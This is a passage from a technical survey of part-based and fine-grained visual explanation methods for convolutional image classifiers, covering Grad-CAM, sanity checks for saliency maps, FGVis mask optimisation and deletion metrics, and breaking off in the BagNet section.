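# Part-based and fine-grained visual explanations for convolutional networks

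## Convolutional networks and the first ways of showing what they respond to

An image classifier is a program that takes a photograph and returns a label, such as the species of a bird. Part-based and fine-grained visual explanations are attempts to show why it returned that label. Some mark the individual pixels that the decision depended on. Others point to parts of the object, such as a beak, a wing bar or a headlight, sometimes alongside similar parts from the classifier's training images. Most of this work concerns convolutional neural networks (CNNs), image models in which each convolutional layer applies the same small learned filters at every position. Much of it also concerns fine-grained classification, which means telling apart similar classes such as bird species or car models. Knowing that the network responded to the bird and not to the sky explains very little in such tasks.

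A post-hoc explanation explains a network that was trained without regard to explainability. A model is interpretable by design when its builders intend its own computation to serve as the explanation. Almost all the early methods are post-hoc, and researchers still use them as baselines for newer ones.

### From pixels to a class score

Take a colour photograph of a cardinal, 224 by 224 pixels, and a network that has to choose among 200 species. The network receives the photograph as three grids of numbers, one each for red, green and blue. Its first layer slides a set of filters across them. A filter is a small block of learned weights, say 3 by 3 positions and deep enough to cover all three colours. At each position the layer multiplies the weights by the numbers underneath, adds up the products, and replaces the sum with zero if it is negative. (That last step is the rectified linear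 unit, or ReLU.) For filter $o$ at position $(i,j)$, with incoming grids $f_u$ and weights $\theta$:

$$f'_o(i,j)=\max\Big(0,\ \sum_{h,w,u}\theta_{h,w,u,o}\,f_u(i+h,\,j+w)\Big)$$

Each filter produces one new grid, called a channel, with high numbers wherever its pattern occurs. The stacked channels are the layer's feature map, though many papers also call each single channel a feature map.

The grid shrinks as it passes through the network, either because the filter moves two positions at a time (a stride of two) or because a max-pooling layer keeps only the largest number in each small neighbourhood. Five halvings reduce the cardinal image from 224 positions per side to 112, 56, 28, 14 and finally 7, so the last feature map is a 7 by 7 grid with, say, 512 channels. The 512 numbers at one cell form a vector, called the latent patch, which describes the image around that location. The part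 of the network that produces this feature map is called the backbone. Researchers usually use one already trained on a large general collection such as ImageNet, which has about 1.3 million training photographs in 1,000 classes.

Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, looked for the image patches that most strongly activated each channel of an ImageNet network. The second layer responded to corners and to combinations of edges and colours, and the third to textures such as mesh. The fourth had channels for dog faces and birds' legs, although nobody had labelled legs for this network. The fifth had channels for whole objects in varying poses.

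How much of the photograph can one cell of the 7 by 7 grid depend on? The cell sits over a tile of 32 by 32 pixels, but its receptive field, meaning all the input pixels that can influence it, is larger. *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) gives the width for a plain chain of $L$ layers with filter widths $k_l$ and strides $s_l$:

$$r_0 = 1+\sum_{l=1}^{L}(k_l-1)\prod_{i=1}^{l-1}s_i$$

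Five layers with 3 by 3 filters and a stride of two give a receptive field $1+2(1+2+4+8+16)=63$ pixels wide, about twice the width of the tile. Every further 3 by 3 layer on the 7 by 7 grid adds another 64, so three more bring the width to 255, wider than the whole photograph. Luo, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, showed that a pixel's influence falls off from the centre in a bell curve and that the effective field fills only a fraction of the theoretical one. Treating a cell as a description of the tile beneath it is therefore a fair approximation, but it isn't guaranteed to hold.

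To get from the grid to a species, many networks use global average pooling: they average each channel over its 49 cells, which leaves 512 numbers $F_k$. Each class $c$ has its own final weights $w_k^c$, and its score is $S_c=\sum_k w_k^c F_k$. The softmax function then turns scores into probabilities:

$$P_c=\frac{\exp S_c}{\sum_{c'}\exp S_{c'}}$$

If there were only three classes, with scores of 5 for cardinal, 3 for summer tanager and 1 for fish crow, the probabilities would be about 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02. A class's probability can therefore rise either because the evidence for it grew or because the evidence for the other classes shrank, so most of the methods below work on the score instead.

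### Pixel gradients, deconvolution and guided backpropagation

Suppose the score were a simple weighted sum of pixel values. Then the size of each pixel's weight would measure its importance. A deep network is nothing like a weighted sum overall, but close to one particular image $I_0$ it behaves approximately like one, and Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, built their method on that:

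$$S_c(I)\approx w^{T}I+b,\qquad w=\left.\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial I}\right|_{I_0}$$

The saliency of a pixel is the largest absolute value of $w$ across its three colour channels. One backward pass through the network, the same operation used in training, produces the whole map. To test the maps, Simonyan and his co-authors turned them into boxes around objects and entered the 2013 ImageNet localisation challenge. The maps located objects roughly, with an error of 46.4%, against 29.9% for the winner, whose system had learned from boxes that people drew.

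The gradient measures sensitivity, which is how much the score would change if a pixel changed slightly. This differs from the pixel's contribution, which is how much of the current score it supplied. (In a weighted sum, the sensitivity to pixel $x_1$ is $w_1$ and its contribution is $w_1x_1$.) Later variants come closer to measuring contribution. Gradient × input multiplies the gradient by the pixel values, and integrated gradients averages the gradient along a path from a blank image to the real one before multiplying. The gradient is also the usual starting point for computing adversarial perturbations, which are small changes to an image, often invisible to people, designed to alter a model's output. Methods that search for important pixels by optimisation, such as FGVis, therefore have to guard against finding these perturbations instead of evidence.

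Zeiler and Fergus had taken a different route, deconvolution, that turned out to be nearly the same. They picked one activation in a high layer, set all the others in that layer to zero, and ran the network's operations in reverse. At a pooling layer they put each value back where the maximum had come from, which they had recorded on the way up; at a ReLU they kept only positive values; at a convolution they applied the same filters flipped. Simonyan and colleagues then worked through these steps one by one and showed that they match the gradient everywhere except at the ReLU. The gradient blocks a signal wherever the ReLU's input was negative on the way up. Deconvolution ignores that input and blocks the signal wherever the signal itself is negative. Guided backpropagation, which Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014), in *Striving for Simplicity*, introduced, blocks in both cases.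 For four units with made-up numbers:

| Input on the way up | Signal coming back | Gradient | Deconvolution | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| −1 | 0.7 | 0 | 0.7 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| −4 | −0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

This rule discards everything that counts against the activation in question, and the resulting pictures are much sharper, showing individual whiskers, feathers and the rim of an eye. Springenberg and colleagues acknowledged the drawback that neither their rule nor deconvolution computes a true gradient.

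All of these maps can look nearly the same for different classes. In *Grad-CAM*, Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) computed guided backpropagation maps for "tiger cat" and "boxer" on a photograph of a cat and a dog. The two maps were almost identical, with both animals outlined in fine detail. Selvaraju and colleagues report the same problem with plain gradients and deconvolution. Such maps can't explain why a network chose one label over the other, which is what needs explaining in fine-grained tasks.

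### Occlusion, class activation maps and Grad-CAM

The most direct test is to cover part of the image and see how the output changes. Zeiler and Fergus slid a grey square across the image and recorded the probability of the correct class at each position. For a photograph of a Pomeranian, the probability dropped sharply when the square covered the dog's face, and if the ball in the picture was still visible, the network switched to "tennis ball". For a picture of a car, the strongest channel in the top convolutional layer responded to lettering on the bodywork, but the classifier's output depended most on the wheel. Finding what activates a channel is therefore not enough to determine what the classification depends on. Occlusion is class-specific because it measures the probability of a chosen class, but it is slow and its resolution is limited by the size of the square. Moving a 32-pixel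 square 8 pixels at a time over the cardinal image requires 625 runs of the network.

Class activation mapping (CAM) gets a class-specific map almost for free. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, noticed that in a network with global average pooling one can swap the order of the two sums in the score. Writing $f_k(x,y)$ for channel $k$ at a cell and $Z$ for the number of cells:

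$$S_c=\sum_k w_k^c\,\frac{1}{Z}\sum_{x,y}f_k(x,y)=\frac{1}{Z}\sum_{x,y}M_c(x,y),\qquad M_c(x,y)=\sum_k w_k^c f_k(x,y)$$

The map $M_c$ has one number per cell, and the average of those numbers is exactly the score. The map becomes a heatmap when it is enlarged to the size of the photograph and laid over it in colour. Which pixels determine each cell's number remains uncertain, for the reasons given above about receptive fields.

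Zhou and colleagues tried the method on birds, using CUB-200-2011 (CUB), which has since become the standard test for part-based methods. It contains 11,788 photographs of 200 species, 5,994 for training and 5,794 for testing, with a box around each bird and marks on its body parts. A simple classifier on top of ImageNet features identified 63.0% of the test birds from the full image. When they cropped each photograph to the bright region of its activation map, accuracy rose to 67.8%, not far below the 70.5% they got with the hand-drawn boxes. The overlap between the map's box and the hand-drawn one was at least half of their combined area in 41.0% of images, compared with 5.5% by chance. These results are decent evidence that the maps find the bird, but the experiment didn't test whether they find the part that separates one sparrow species from another.

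CAM needs a particular kind of network, and Zhou and colleagues had to remove layers from existing ones and retrain them, which usually cost 1 to 2 percentage points of accuracy. Gradient-weighted class activation mapping, or Grad-CAM, removes that requirement, which makes it fully post-hoc. In place of the final weights it uses gradients. For class score $y^c$ and channel $A^k$, average the gradient over all cells to get one weight per channel, combine the channels with those weights, and discard negative results:

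$$\alpha_k^c=\frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}},\qquad L^c=\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k\alpha_k^c A^k\Big)$$

A tiny case shows the arithmetic. Let the last layer have a 2 by 2 grid and two channels, one that responds to red crests ($A^1$) and one that responds to leaves ($A^2$), and let $G^1$ and $G^2$ be the gradients of the cardinal score with respect to them:

$$A^1=\begin{pmatrix}4&0\\2&0\end{pmatrix}\quad A^2=\begin{pmatrix}0&1\\1&5\end{pmatrix}\quad G^1=\begin{pmatrix}2&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix}\quad G^2=\begin{pmatrix}-0.2&-0.2\\-0.2&-0.2\end{pmatrix}$$

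The averages are $\alpha_1=0.5$ and $\alpha_2=-0.2$. The weighted sum and the final map are then:

$$0.5A^1-0.2A^2=\begin{pmatrix}2.0&-0.2\\0.8&-1.0\end{pmatrix}\ \longrightarrow\ L=\begin{pmatrix}2.0&0\\0.8&0\end{pmatrix}$$

The top left cell lights up, the leaves at the bottom right vanish, and the bottom left cell shows at 40% of full brightness. But as $G^1$ shows, this network's score depends on the crest channel only in the top left cell. The bottom left cell is bright because averaging spread the weight over the whole grid. HiResCAM instead multiplies each cell by its own gradient, which gives the bottom left cell $0\times2-0.2\times1=-0.2$, slightly against "cardinal". *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks* (2020) proves that HiResCAM reflects the locations the model used in any CNN that ends in a single fully connected layer,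 and that Grad-CAM has no such guarantee. On natural photographs, the Grad-CAM maps were often bigger and rounder than they should have been. The problem disappears in a network with global average pooling, since the gradient is then the same in every cell and Grad-CAM reduces to CAM, apart from a constant factor and the final ReLU.

On the cat-and-dog photograph, Grad-CAM's "cat" map covered the cat and its "dog" map covered the dog, a separation the pixel methods could not produce. In the ImageNet localisation test, Selvaraju and colleagues measured an error of 56.5% for the top label, compared with 57.2% for CAM and 61.1% for plain gradients. CAM was slightly ahead when they counted the top five labels. Grad-CAM did not reduce classification accuracy because it left the network unchanged. They also reported that their visualisations helped untrained people pick the better of two networks.

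Grad-CAM maps have low resolution. The network in Selvaraju and colleagues' main experiments had a 14 by 14 grid, and the grid for the cardinal image is only 7 by 7, so the bird's whole head may fill two or three cells. Selvaraju and colleagues tried to recover the detail with Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the enlarged Grad-CAM map by the guided backpropagation map, pixel by pixel. This brought out the stripes on the cat. Neither kind of map shows what a region resembles. A bright patch over the cardinal's head could mean the network responded to the crest, the black face or just the colour red, and it doesn't show which other birds would have produced the same response.

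### The sanity checks

Most of the evidence so far is about localisation, or whether a map highlights the object. In *Overview of Class Activation Maps for Visualization Explainability*, Pham (2023) distinguishes this from faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation reflects what the model computed. A map could highlight the bird every time and still have nothing to do with what the network computed, because the bird is usually the most conspicuous thing in the picture.

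Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, proposed two tests of saliency maps. In the first, they replaced a trained network's weights with random values, one block of layers at a time from the output back towards the input, recomputing the map each time. In the second, they shuffled the labels of the training images, trained a new network until it had memorised more than 95% of them, and compared its maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels. A map that hardly changes in these tests can't be explaining what the network learned.

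Guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed the test. When Adebayo and colleagues randomised an ImageNet network in 17 stages, the maps these methods produced for a photograph of a junco stayed practically the same to the end. The maps from plain gradients and Grad-CAM changed, so those methods passed. Integrated gradients and gradient × input gave a mixed result. The signs of their values became scrambled almost at once, but the outline of the bird remained visible through several stages. Adebayo and colleagues traced this to the multiplication by the input, since random numbers multiplied by a picture of a bird still look like a bird. Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021) came to the same conclusion in *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*. The 2018 paper also showed that the output of an edge detector, a classical tool that involves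 no training and no model, looked strikingly like guided backpropagation.

Grad-CAM passed less clearly than people sometimes assume. Adebayo and colleagues measured the similarity between maps in several ways, and on the structural similarity index (SSIM), Grad-CAM's scores stayed among the highest, along with those of the two methods that failed.

Yona and Greenfeld (2021) later questioned the test itself in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They pointed out that a typical ImageNet photograph has one centred object, so the maps of a trained and an untrained network may both fall on it even if the method is sound. They built tasks where the two maps should differ. In one, each image joined two small photographs, for instance an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. The guided backpropagation map covered only the espresso for the trained network and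 both halves for a random network. These example maps from small artificial tasks are enough to refute the claim that guided backpropagation is independent of the model, but they don't show that it is a good explanation. Yona and Greenfeld conclude, more modestly, that the test is too weak to rank methods.

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, went further and started from a contradiction. Over 1,000 ImageNet images, they replaced the regions that each map ranked highest with blurred copies and watched the prediction fall. Guided backpropagation, which does badly on randomisation, clearly beat plain gradients, gradient × input and integrated gradients here. They offer two reasons for the mismatch:

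- Noise scores well. SSIM depends on the covariance between two maps, and two unrelated noisy maps have a covariance near zero, so a method that outputs static looks maximally sensitive to the weights. Gradients of deep networks are noisy in just this way.
- A network with random upper layers is not a blank slate. Features that the intact lower layers ignore stay ignored, and strong activations tend to stay influential. When Binder and colleagues randomised one late layer of a network with skip connections (shortcuts that carry signals around a layer), the class scores barely moved, so a faithful map ought to have stayed much the same as well.

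Binder and colleagues accept that changing the weights should change the explanation, but they would use the test only as a yes-or-no check, not to rank the methods that pass. They acknowledge that their own occlusion test is also imperfect, because a partly blurred photograph is unlike anything in the training data.

Researchers still run the checks in 2026 and have adopted some of these corrections. *Playing the network backward* (2026) keeps the randomisation test but drops SSIM, citing Binder's work. *FedXCrop* (2026), on recognising crop diseases, applies the test to 40 photographs from four apple classes. When only the final classifier was randomised, the rank correlation between old and new maps was 0.39 for Grad-CAM and 0.75 for SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image. SmoothGrad's correlation fell to about 0.3 only once the randomisation reached deeper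 blocks. In 2018 SmoothGrad had changed substantially under the shuffled-label test. Forty images is a small sample, but the discrepancy suggests that passing one test on one network does not guarantee that a method will pass others.

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes passing these checks as necessary but not sufficient, and Grad-CAM illustrates why. In *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024) trained a network built so that the lower part of the image could not affect its output. Grad-CAM and most related methods can still give such a region positive scores.

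## FGVis: selecting the pixels that carry a prediction

Occlusion with a sliding grey square can only find regions of the square's own size and shape. Fong and Vedaldi (2017), in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, instead used an optimiser to search for the smallest part of the image whose removal destroys the prediction, or the smallest part that preserves the prediction on its own. Wagner, Köhler and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretable and Fine-Grained Visual Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, extended this search to individual pixels. Their method, FGVis (fine-grained visual explanation), is post-hoc, like Grad-CAM.

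### Searching for the smallest region

Both methods adjust a mask $m$, a grid of numbers between 0 and 1 laid over the photograph $x$. Where the mask is 1 the pixel stays, and where it is 0 the pixel of a reference image $r$ takes its place:

$$e = m\cdot x+(1-m)\cdot r$$

The reference should contain as little information as possible. Fong and Vedaldi tried a constant colour, random noise and a blurred copy of the photograph, and mostly used the blur. Wagner and colleagues used plain grey, the average colour of the training data. With $P_c(e)$ for the probability of class $c$ on the masked image, the two searches are:

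$$\text{preservation: } \min_m\ -\log P_c(e)+\lambda\lVert m\rVert_1 \qquad\quad \text{deletion: } \min_m\ P_c(e)+\lambda\lVert 1-m\rVert_1$$

The term $\lVert m\rVert_1$ is the sum of the mask's entries, which is roughly the amount of image kept, and $\lVert 1-m\rVert_1$ is the amount removed. The coefficient $\lambda$ sets the penalty per pixel. The network's weights stay fixed while the optimiser updates the mask along the gradient for a few hundred steps, usually starting from a mask of ones.

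The two searches can select different pixels in the same photograph. The optimiser might have to keep the crest, the bill and some red plumage to preserve the prediction "cardinal". To delete that prediction, it might only need to remove the black face, if the network then switches to "summer tanager". Wagner and colleagues found that deletion masks were sparser and suggest that this is why, using dog breeds as their example.

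Anyone can check a mask of this kind by editing the photograph. For an image labelled "chocolate sauce", Fong and Vedaldi's deletion mask covered the spoon but not the jar of sauce. They then blurred each by hand and found that the spoon did matter more to the prediction.

### How a mask can invent evidence

A mask for a 224 by 224 photograph has about 50,000 adjustable numbers, and FGVis has three times as many because each colour channel gets its own mask. With so many numbers to adjust, searching for a mask is similar to searching for an adversarial perturbation. In Fong and Vedaldi's experiments, one unconstrained mask had structured swirls along the rim of a cup, and another had sharp artefacts in the sky but left a pole visible. Both masks changed the prediction without removing the object.

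To make such patterns hard to form, they shifted the mask by a few random pixels at each step, penalised differences between neighbouring mask values, and optimised a 28 by 28 grid that they then enlarged eightfold. These constraints also prevent the mask from following fine details such as a whisker or the edge of a feather.

Gupta, Saunshi and colleagues (2022) later measured the effect of smoothing in *New Definitions and Evaluations for Saliency Methods*. They call a method sound if it can't produce convincing evidence for a label that the network considered improbable. On a ten-class subset of ImageNet, optimising a coarser mask raised their own method's soundness from 0.58 to 0.84, where 1 is perfect. But a smoothed mask could still produce misleading evidence. For one small photograph of a bird, the network gave "frog" a probability of at most 1 in 100,000. When the pixels ranked highest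 by a smoothed mask optimised for "frog" were gradually restored to a grey canvas, that probability averaged about 0.71. Every visible pixel came from the bird photograph, so the arrangement of grey pixels must have supplied some of the signal.

### The gradient rule

Wagner and colleagues restricted the network's response to the masked image instead of restricting the mask. The masked image may activate a neuron no more strongly than the original photograph did. If neurons indicate features such as edges or object parts, the explanation can contain only features that were present at the same location in the photograph.

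Let $h(x)$ be a neuron's activation on the photograph and $h(e)$ its activation on the masked image. The permitted range runs from $\min(0,h(x))$ to $\max(0,h(x))$. During the backward pass, the neuron receives a signal $\bar\gamma$ that measures how the objective would change with its activation. FGVis passes this signal on unchanged if $h(e)$ lies in the permitted range and replaces it with zero otherwise. It does this at every nonlinearity before the final classification layer. The forward pass is unchanged, so the probabilities are those of the original network. FGVis adds no extra setting to tune.

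Take a ReLU neuron that responds when one pixel is brighter than another, with activation $h=\max(0,\,m_1x_1-m_2x_2)$. In the photograph $x_1=3$ and $x_2=1$, so $h(x)=2$ and the permitted range is 0 to 2. Suppose that raising this activation by 1 would raise the class score by 0.8.

| $m_1$ | $m_2$ | Activation | Within range? | Signal passed back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2.0 | yes | 0.8 |
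| 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | yes | 0.8 |
| 1 | 0.9 | 2.1 | no | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 3.0 | no | 0 |

The second pixel lowers this neuron's activation, so the optimiser can raise the class score by erasing that pixel. Without the rule, it could continue until $m_2=0$ and the activation reached 3, up from 2 in the photograph. The rule stops the neuron from contributing to the search as soon as a step takes its activation above 2.

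If the pixel values are swapped, so that $x_1=1$ and $x_2=3$, the neuron is inactive on the photograph because $1-3$ is negative, and the only activation it is permitted is zero. Erasing the second pixel would give it an activation of 1. If the neuron normally helps to detect headlights, erasing part of the bird would then create evidence for a headlight. FGVis blocks the gradient in this case too.

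The rule only roughly implements the idea behind it. *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (Zhang and McMillan, 2025) points out that it blocks every gradient of an out-of-range neuron, including one that would bring the neuron back into range. The rule also sets no limit on lowering activations, so an optimiser can still raise a class score by switching off neurons that lower it.

To test the defence, Wagner and colleagues tried to generate explanations for classes that were not in the picture. They took 1,000 ImageNet images, chose the class with the lowest predicted probability for each, and dropped the sparsity term to make the task easier. Without the rule, the optimiser produced an image that the network classified as the absent class in 100% of cases on all four networks. With the rule, it succeeded in 0.2% of cases on VGG16 and in none on AlexNet, ResNet50 and GoogLeNet. Starting from a black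 image gave almost the same result. Zhang and McMillan added the rule to their own optimiser and repeated the black-image test on the same four networks. The success rate was 0.1% with the rule and between 93% and 98% without it.

This is strong evidence that the rule stops the optimiser from creating a limousine from a photograph of a lizard. Fine-grained classes are harder because they have so many features in common. A summer tanager shares most of its features with a cardinal, so a rule that only forbids absent features blocks much less. Wagner and colleagues did not test such similar classes in this way.

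### The deletion score

Wagner and colleagues tested faithfulness numerically with the deletion metric introduced in *RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018). To compute it, one replaces pixels with grey, starting with the most important, records the probability of the predicted class after each step, and takes the area under the resulting curve. If the probability falls from 0.9 to 0.3, 0.1, 0 and 0 as each quarter of the pixels is removed, the area is about 0.21. If it falls to 0.8, 0.5, 0.1 and 0, the area is about 0.46. The lower score is better because it means the decisive pixels were ranked closer to the top. A companion metric, insertion, starts from a blurred or blank image and restores the most important pixels first, so a higher score is better.

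RISE, the method that Petsiuk and colleagues proposed in the same paper, needs no access to the network's interior. It draws thousands of random 7 by 7 grids of zeros and ones, enlarges them smoothly, multiplies the photograph by each, and averages the masks, weighting each by the class probability it produced. A pixel scores highly if the network tended to recognise the object when that pixel was visible. The deletion scores on ImageNet were:

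| Method | ResNet50 | VGG16 |
|---|---|---|
| Sliding grey square | 0.1421 | 0.1158 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.1232 | 0.1087 |
| LIME (removes whole image segments) | 0.1217 | 0.1014 |
| RISE | 0.1076 | 0.0980 |
| FGVis | 0.0644 | 0.0636 |

FGVis wins by a wide margin, but this is weaker evidence of faithfulness than it seems. Its deletion search looks for pixels whose replacement with grey lowers the class probability, and the metric measures the class probability after replacing pixels with grey. *Believe The HiPe* (2021) acknowledges a similar overlap, predicting that its own method will score well because it perturbs the image much as the metric does. Wagner and colleagues also copied the other methods' scores from Petsiuk and colleagues' paper, and all four of those methods produce coarse maps.

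Other pixel-level methods also get low deletion scores, including some that seem poor in other respects. Deleting scattered important pixels apparently disrupts a prediction easily, but inserting them does little to support it. Zhang and McMillan ran many methods under one protocol. On ResNet50 and ImageNet, integrated gradients had a better deletion score than Grad-CAM (0.065 against 0.139) but a much worse insertion score (0.154 against 0.563). *Benchmarking and Survey of Explanation Methods for Black Box Models* (2021) found the same pattern on ImageNet. Two pixel-level methods, LRP and DeepLift, were better than RISE on deletion by 0.014 to 0.044 and worse on insertion by 0.28 to 0.50.

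Even a random map can do quite well on the deletion test. In Gupta and colleagues' experiments, a map of random numbers had a deletion score of 0.45, better than the 0.58 of Fong and Vedaldi's method. *endoExplain* (2026) compared five relatives of CAM with random deletion on colonoscopy images. On the 172 images with high scores, random deletion lowered the class score by 1.9 on average, more than any of the five maps did. *Evaluating classification and explainability in multimodal petrographic image analysis* (2026) tested deletion on 30 grains in slices of rock, and could not rank its methods or separate them clearly from random order. The samples are small, but the likely explanation applies generally. A photograph covered in grey dots is unlike anything in the training data, so the probability may fall because the image has become strange rather than because the evidence has gone. Petsiuk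 and colleagues themselves wrote that the aim in deletion is "to fool the classifier as quickly as possible".

The ranking of methods also depends on what replaces the deleted pixels. *Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2025) found this when scoring more than 15 methods on over 2,000 ImageNet images, and proves that it happens even for a linear score $\sum_i w_ix_i$. Setting pixel $i$ to zero lowers the score by $w_ix_i$, so gradient × input gives the ideal order. Adding random positive noise changes the score by an amount proportional to $w_i$ on average, so the plain gradient gives the ideal order instead. None of the usual fill-ins removed the information while keeping the image natural. Deletion does better than insertion in one respect, because about 80% of its score accumulates while the images are still fairly close to normal ones, whereas insertion collects most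 of its score on images that are not.

The figure of 0.0644 therefore shows that FGVis finds small sets of pixels to which the network is very sensitive, but not that the network used those pixels to make its original prediction.

### School buses and retinal lesions

Two further experiments depend less on the deletion score. Because FGVis masks each colour channel separately, its maps can show colour as well as position. On VGG16, explanations for "school bus" were mostly yellow, while those for "minivan" consisted of edges and often did not show the car's colour. Wagner and colleagues checked this by rearranging the colour channels of the test photographs, which changes the objects' colours but not their shapes. Of the 21 minivans that the network had classified correctly, 83.3% kept their label, compared with only 8.3% of the 42 school buses.

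This is a good use of an explanation, since the maps suggested a hypothesis and a separate experiment confirmed it. But the two classes provide only one comparison. Although the rearrangement test covered all 1,000 classes (recognition of zebras was unaffected, while French loaves were no longer recognised at all), Wagner and colleagues did not check whether the colours in the maps predicted the results for the other classes.

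In the medical experiment, Wagner and colleagues trained a network to decide whether a retinal photograph showed a case of diabetic retinopathy, retinal damage caused by diabetes, that needed referral. The network learned only from whole-image labels, with no lesions marked. They applied the deletion search to 89 photographs from another collection, on which four experts had outlined lesions, and counted a pixel as diseased if at least three experts agreed. For each type of lesion, the table shows the percentage of images containing it in which this method and an earlier one based on class activation maps found it. A lesion counted as found only if the highlighted region overlapped the experts' outline by at least the stated amount.

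| Lesion | CAM-based, 50% overlap | FGVis, 50% overlap | FGVis, 25% overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haemorrhages | 97.2 | 90.5 | 100 |
| Hard exudates | 93.3 | 81.6 | 94.7 |
| Soft exudates | 81.8 | 80.0 | 90.0 |
| Red small dots | 50 | 86.0 | 88.4 |

Wagner and colleagues present the 25% figures first because their masks are fine and the experts' outlines are coarse. That is reasonable, but it holds FGVis to a lower threshold than its rival. When both are held to 50%, FGVis does worse on three of the four lesion types. It does much better on the red small dots, the earliest sign of the disease, which often cover only a few pixels and which a 7 by 7 heatmap could hardly isolate. The table also doesn't report false alarms. FGVis highlighted parts of the blood vessels and the optic disc, which the experts had not outlined. Wagner and colleagues reply that changes there can also indicate the disease,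 but they did not measure how often the highlighting was right.

### Can people read the maps?

Wagner and colleagues call their explanations interpretable, but the paper contains no experiment with people. They support the claim with examples, some of which are persuasive. In a photograph with a chain-link fence, the mask for "fence" follows the wires. In other pictures, masks separate a dog from an overlapping ball.

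Such maps may also be hard to read. Most of the highlighted pixels lie along edges, and a viewer can't tell from a thin outline of a bird whether the network needed the shape of the bill or the contrast beside it. The masks are so sparse that Wagner and colleagues printed them larger than the maps of competing methods. On ResNet50 the masks also show a regular grid, faintly visible even outside the object, which probably comes from the network's architecture. A viewer can't easily distinguish this pattern from evidence about the bird. *Poly-CAM* (2022), which proposes a high-resolution relative of CAM, calls visual assessment the "golden standard" for comparing maps. That seems too trusting, since guided backpropagation produced crisp pictures but failed the randomisation test.

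### Later fine-grained methods

Some later work gets fine detail without searching for a mask. Qiu, Jin and Zhang (2023), in *Empowering CAM-Based Methods with Capability to Generate Fine-Grained and High-Faithfulness Explanations*, start from the cells of a Grad-CAM map and pass their importance back one layer at a time. If two earlier cells contributed 3 and 1 to a cell with an importance of 8, they receive 6 and 2. The process can continue down to single pixels. Qiu and colleagues kept the most important half of the pixels, blurred the rest, and measured the average fall in class probability on 2,000 images. At an early layer of VGG-16, the fall was 19.65% for their method and 83.80% for Grad-CAM. Grad-CAM was not meant for early layers, so Layer-CAM, which was, is the fairer comparison. Its average fall was 30.76%.

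Zhang and McMillan also used optimised masks, and asked whether the network reaches the right answer on a masked image by the same internal route as on the original. They first optimised masks for insertion with no defence and got the best insertion score of any method, 0.849 on ResNet50. They then switched off the channels that mattered most to the prediction on the original image and measured insertion again. The undefended masks kept 82% of their score, while established methods kept between about a third and a half, so the network was evidently reaching the same label through other channels when given the undefended masks.

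Zhang and McMillan's own gradient filter, ClipGrad, is similar to the FGVis rule. It blocks only updates that would move an activation further from its original value, so in the example above it would allow the neuron to return from 2.1 to 2. On CUB with ResNet50, one ClipGrad variant was among the few methods to do well on both insertion and deletion, scoring 0.647 and 0.044, compared with 0.612 and 0.098 for Grad-CAM. Zhang and McMillan tested the FGVis rule only on black images, so FGVis is not included in that ranking, and its internal route has no score either.

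Optimised masks are still used in 2026. *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) searches for sufficient pixels in vision transformers, a newer kind of image model, and takes the median of three separate masks to reduce the effect of chance. Scoring has also become more careful. *Learn to Rank* (2026) averages its deletion and insertion results over black, average-colour and blurred fill-ins. *A Search Worth a Billion Pixels* (2026) deals with images so large that the evidence may occupy less than 0.01% of the image, so a first deletion step of ordinary size could remove all of it. The paper therefore starts with much smaller steps, and it reports localisation alongside deletion because neither measure is enough alone.

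## BagNet and B-cos networks: predictions that split exactly into local contributions

It is hard to tell from masking tests how much each part of an image contributed to an ordinary CNN's prediction, because the effect of one part depends on all the others. BagNet and B-cos networks are designed so that the class score is a sum over locations in the image, and the heatmap shows the terms of that sum.

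### BagNet: averaging the scores of small patches

Class activation maps already average to the class score. But the receptive field of each cell may cover the whole photograph, so a high value over a cardinal's crest may come partly from its tail. *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet* (Brendel and Bethge, 2019) removed this ambiguity by shrinking the receptive field. It replaced most of the 3 by 3 filters in ResNet-50, a standard 50-layer network, with 1 by 1 filters, which combine the channels at one position and ignore its neighbours. In the resulting networks, BagNet-9, BagNet-17 and BagNet-33, a latent patch depends on a square at most 9, 17 or 33 pixels wide.

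Nobody has to cut up the photograph. As Brendel and Bethge, in *bag of local features models*, explain to users of their code, the network runs on the whole image, and the small receptive fields make this equivalent to processing each patch separately. For each patch $p$ it computes 2,048 features, and a linear classifier turns these into a score $s_c(p)$ for every class. The score for the image is the average over all $N$ patches:

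$$S_c=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{p=1}^{N}s_c(p)$$

BagNet is named after bag-of-features models, which counted how often certain local patterns occurred in an image and ignored where they occurred. These models were among the most successful image classifiers before deep learning.

Suppose a photograph had only three patches and the network only two classes:

| Patch | Cardinal | Summer tanager | Difference |
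|---|---|---|---|
| Crest | 6 | −3 | 9 |
| Red wing | 4 | 5 | −1 |
| Leaves | −1 | 1 | −2 |
| Average (class score) | 3 | 1 | 2 |

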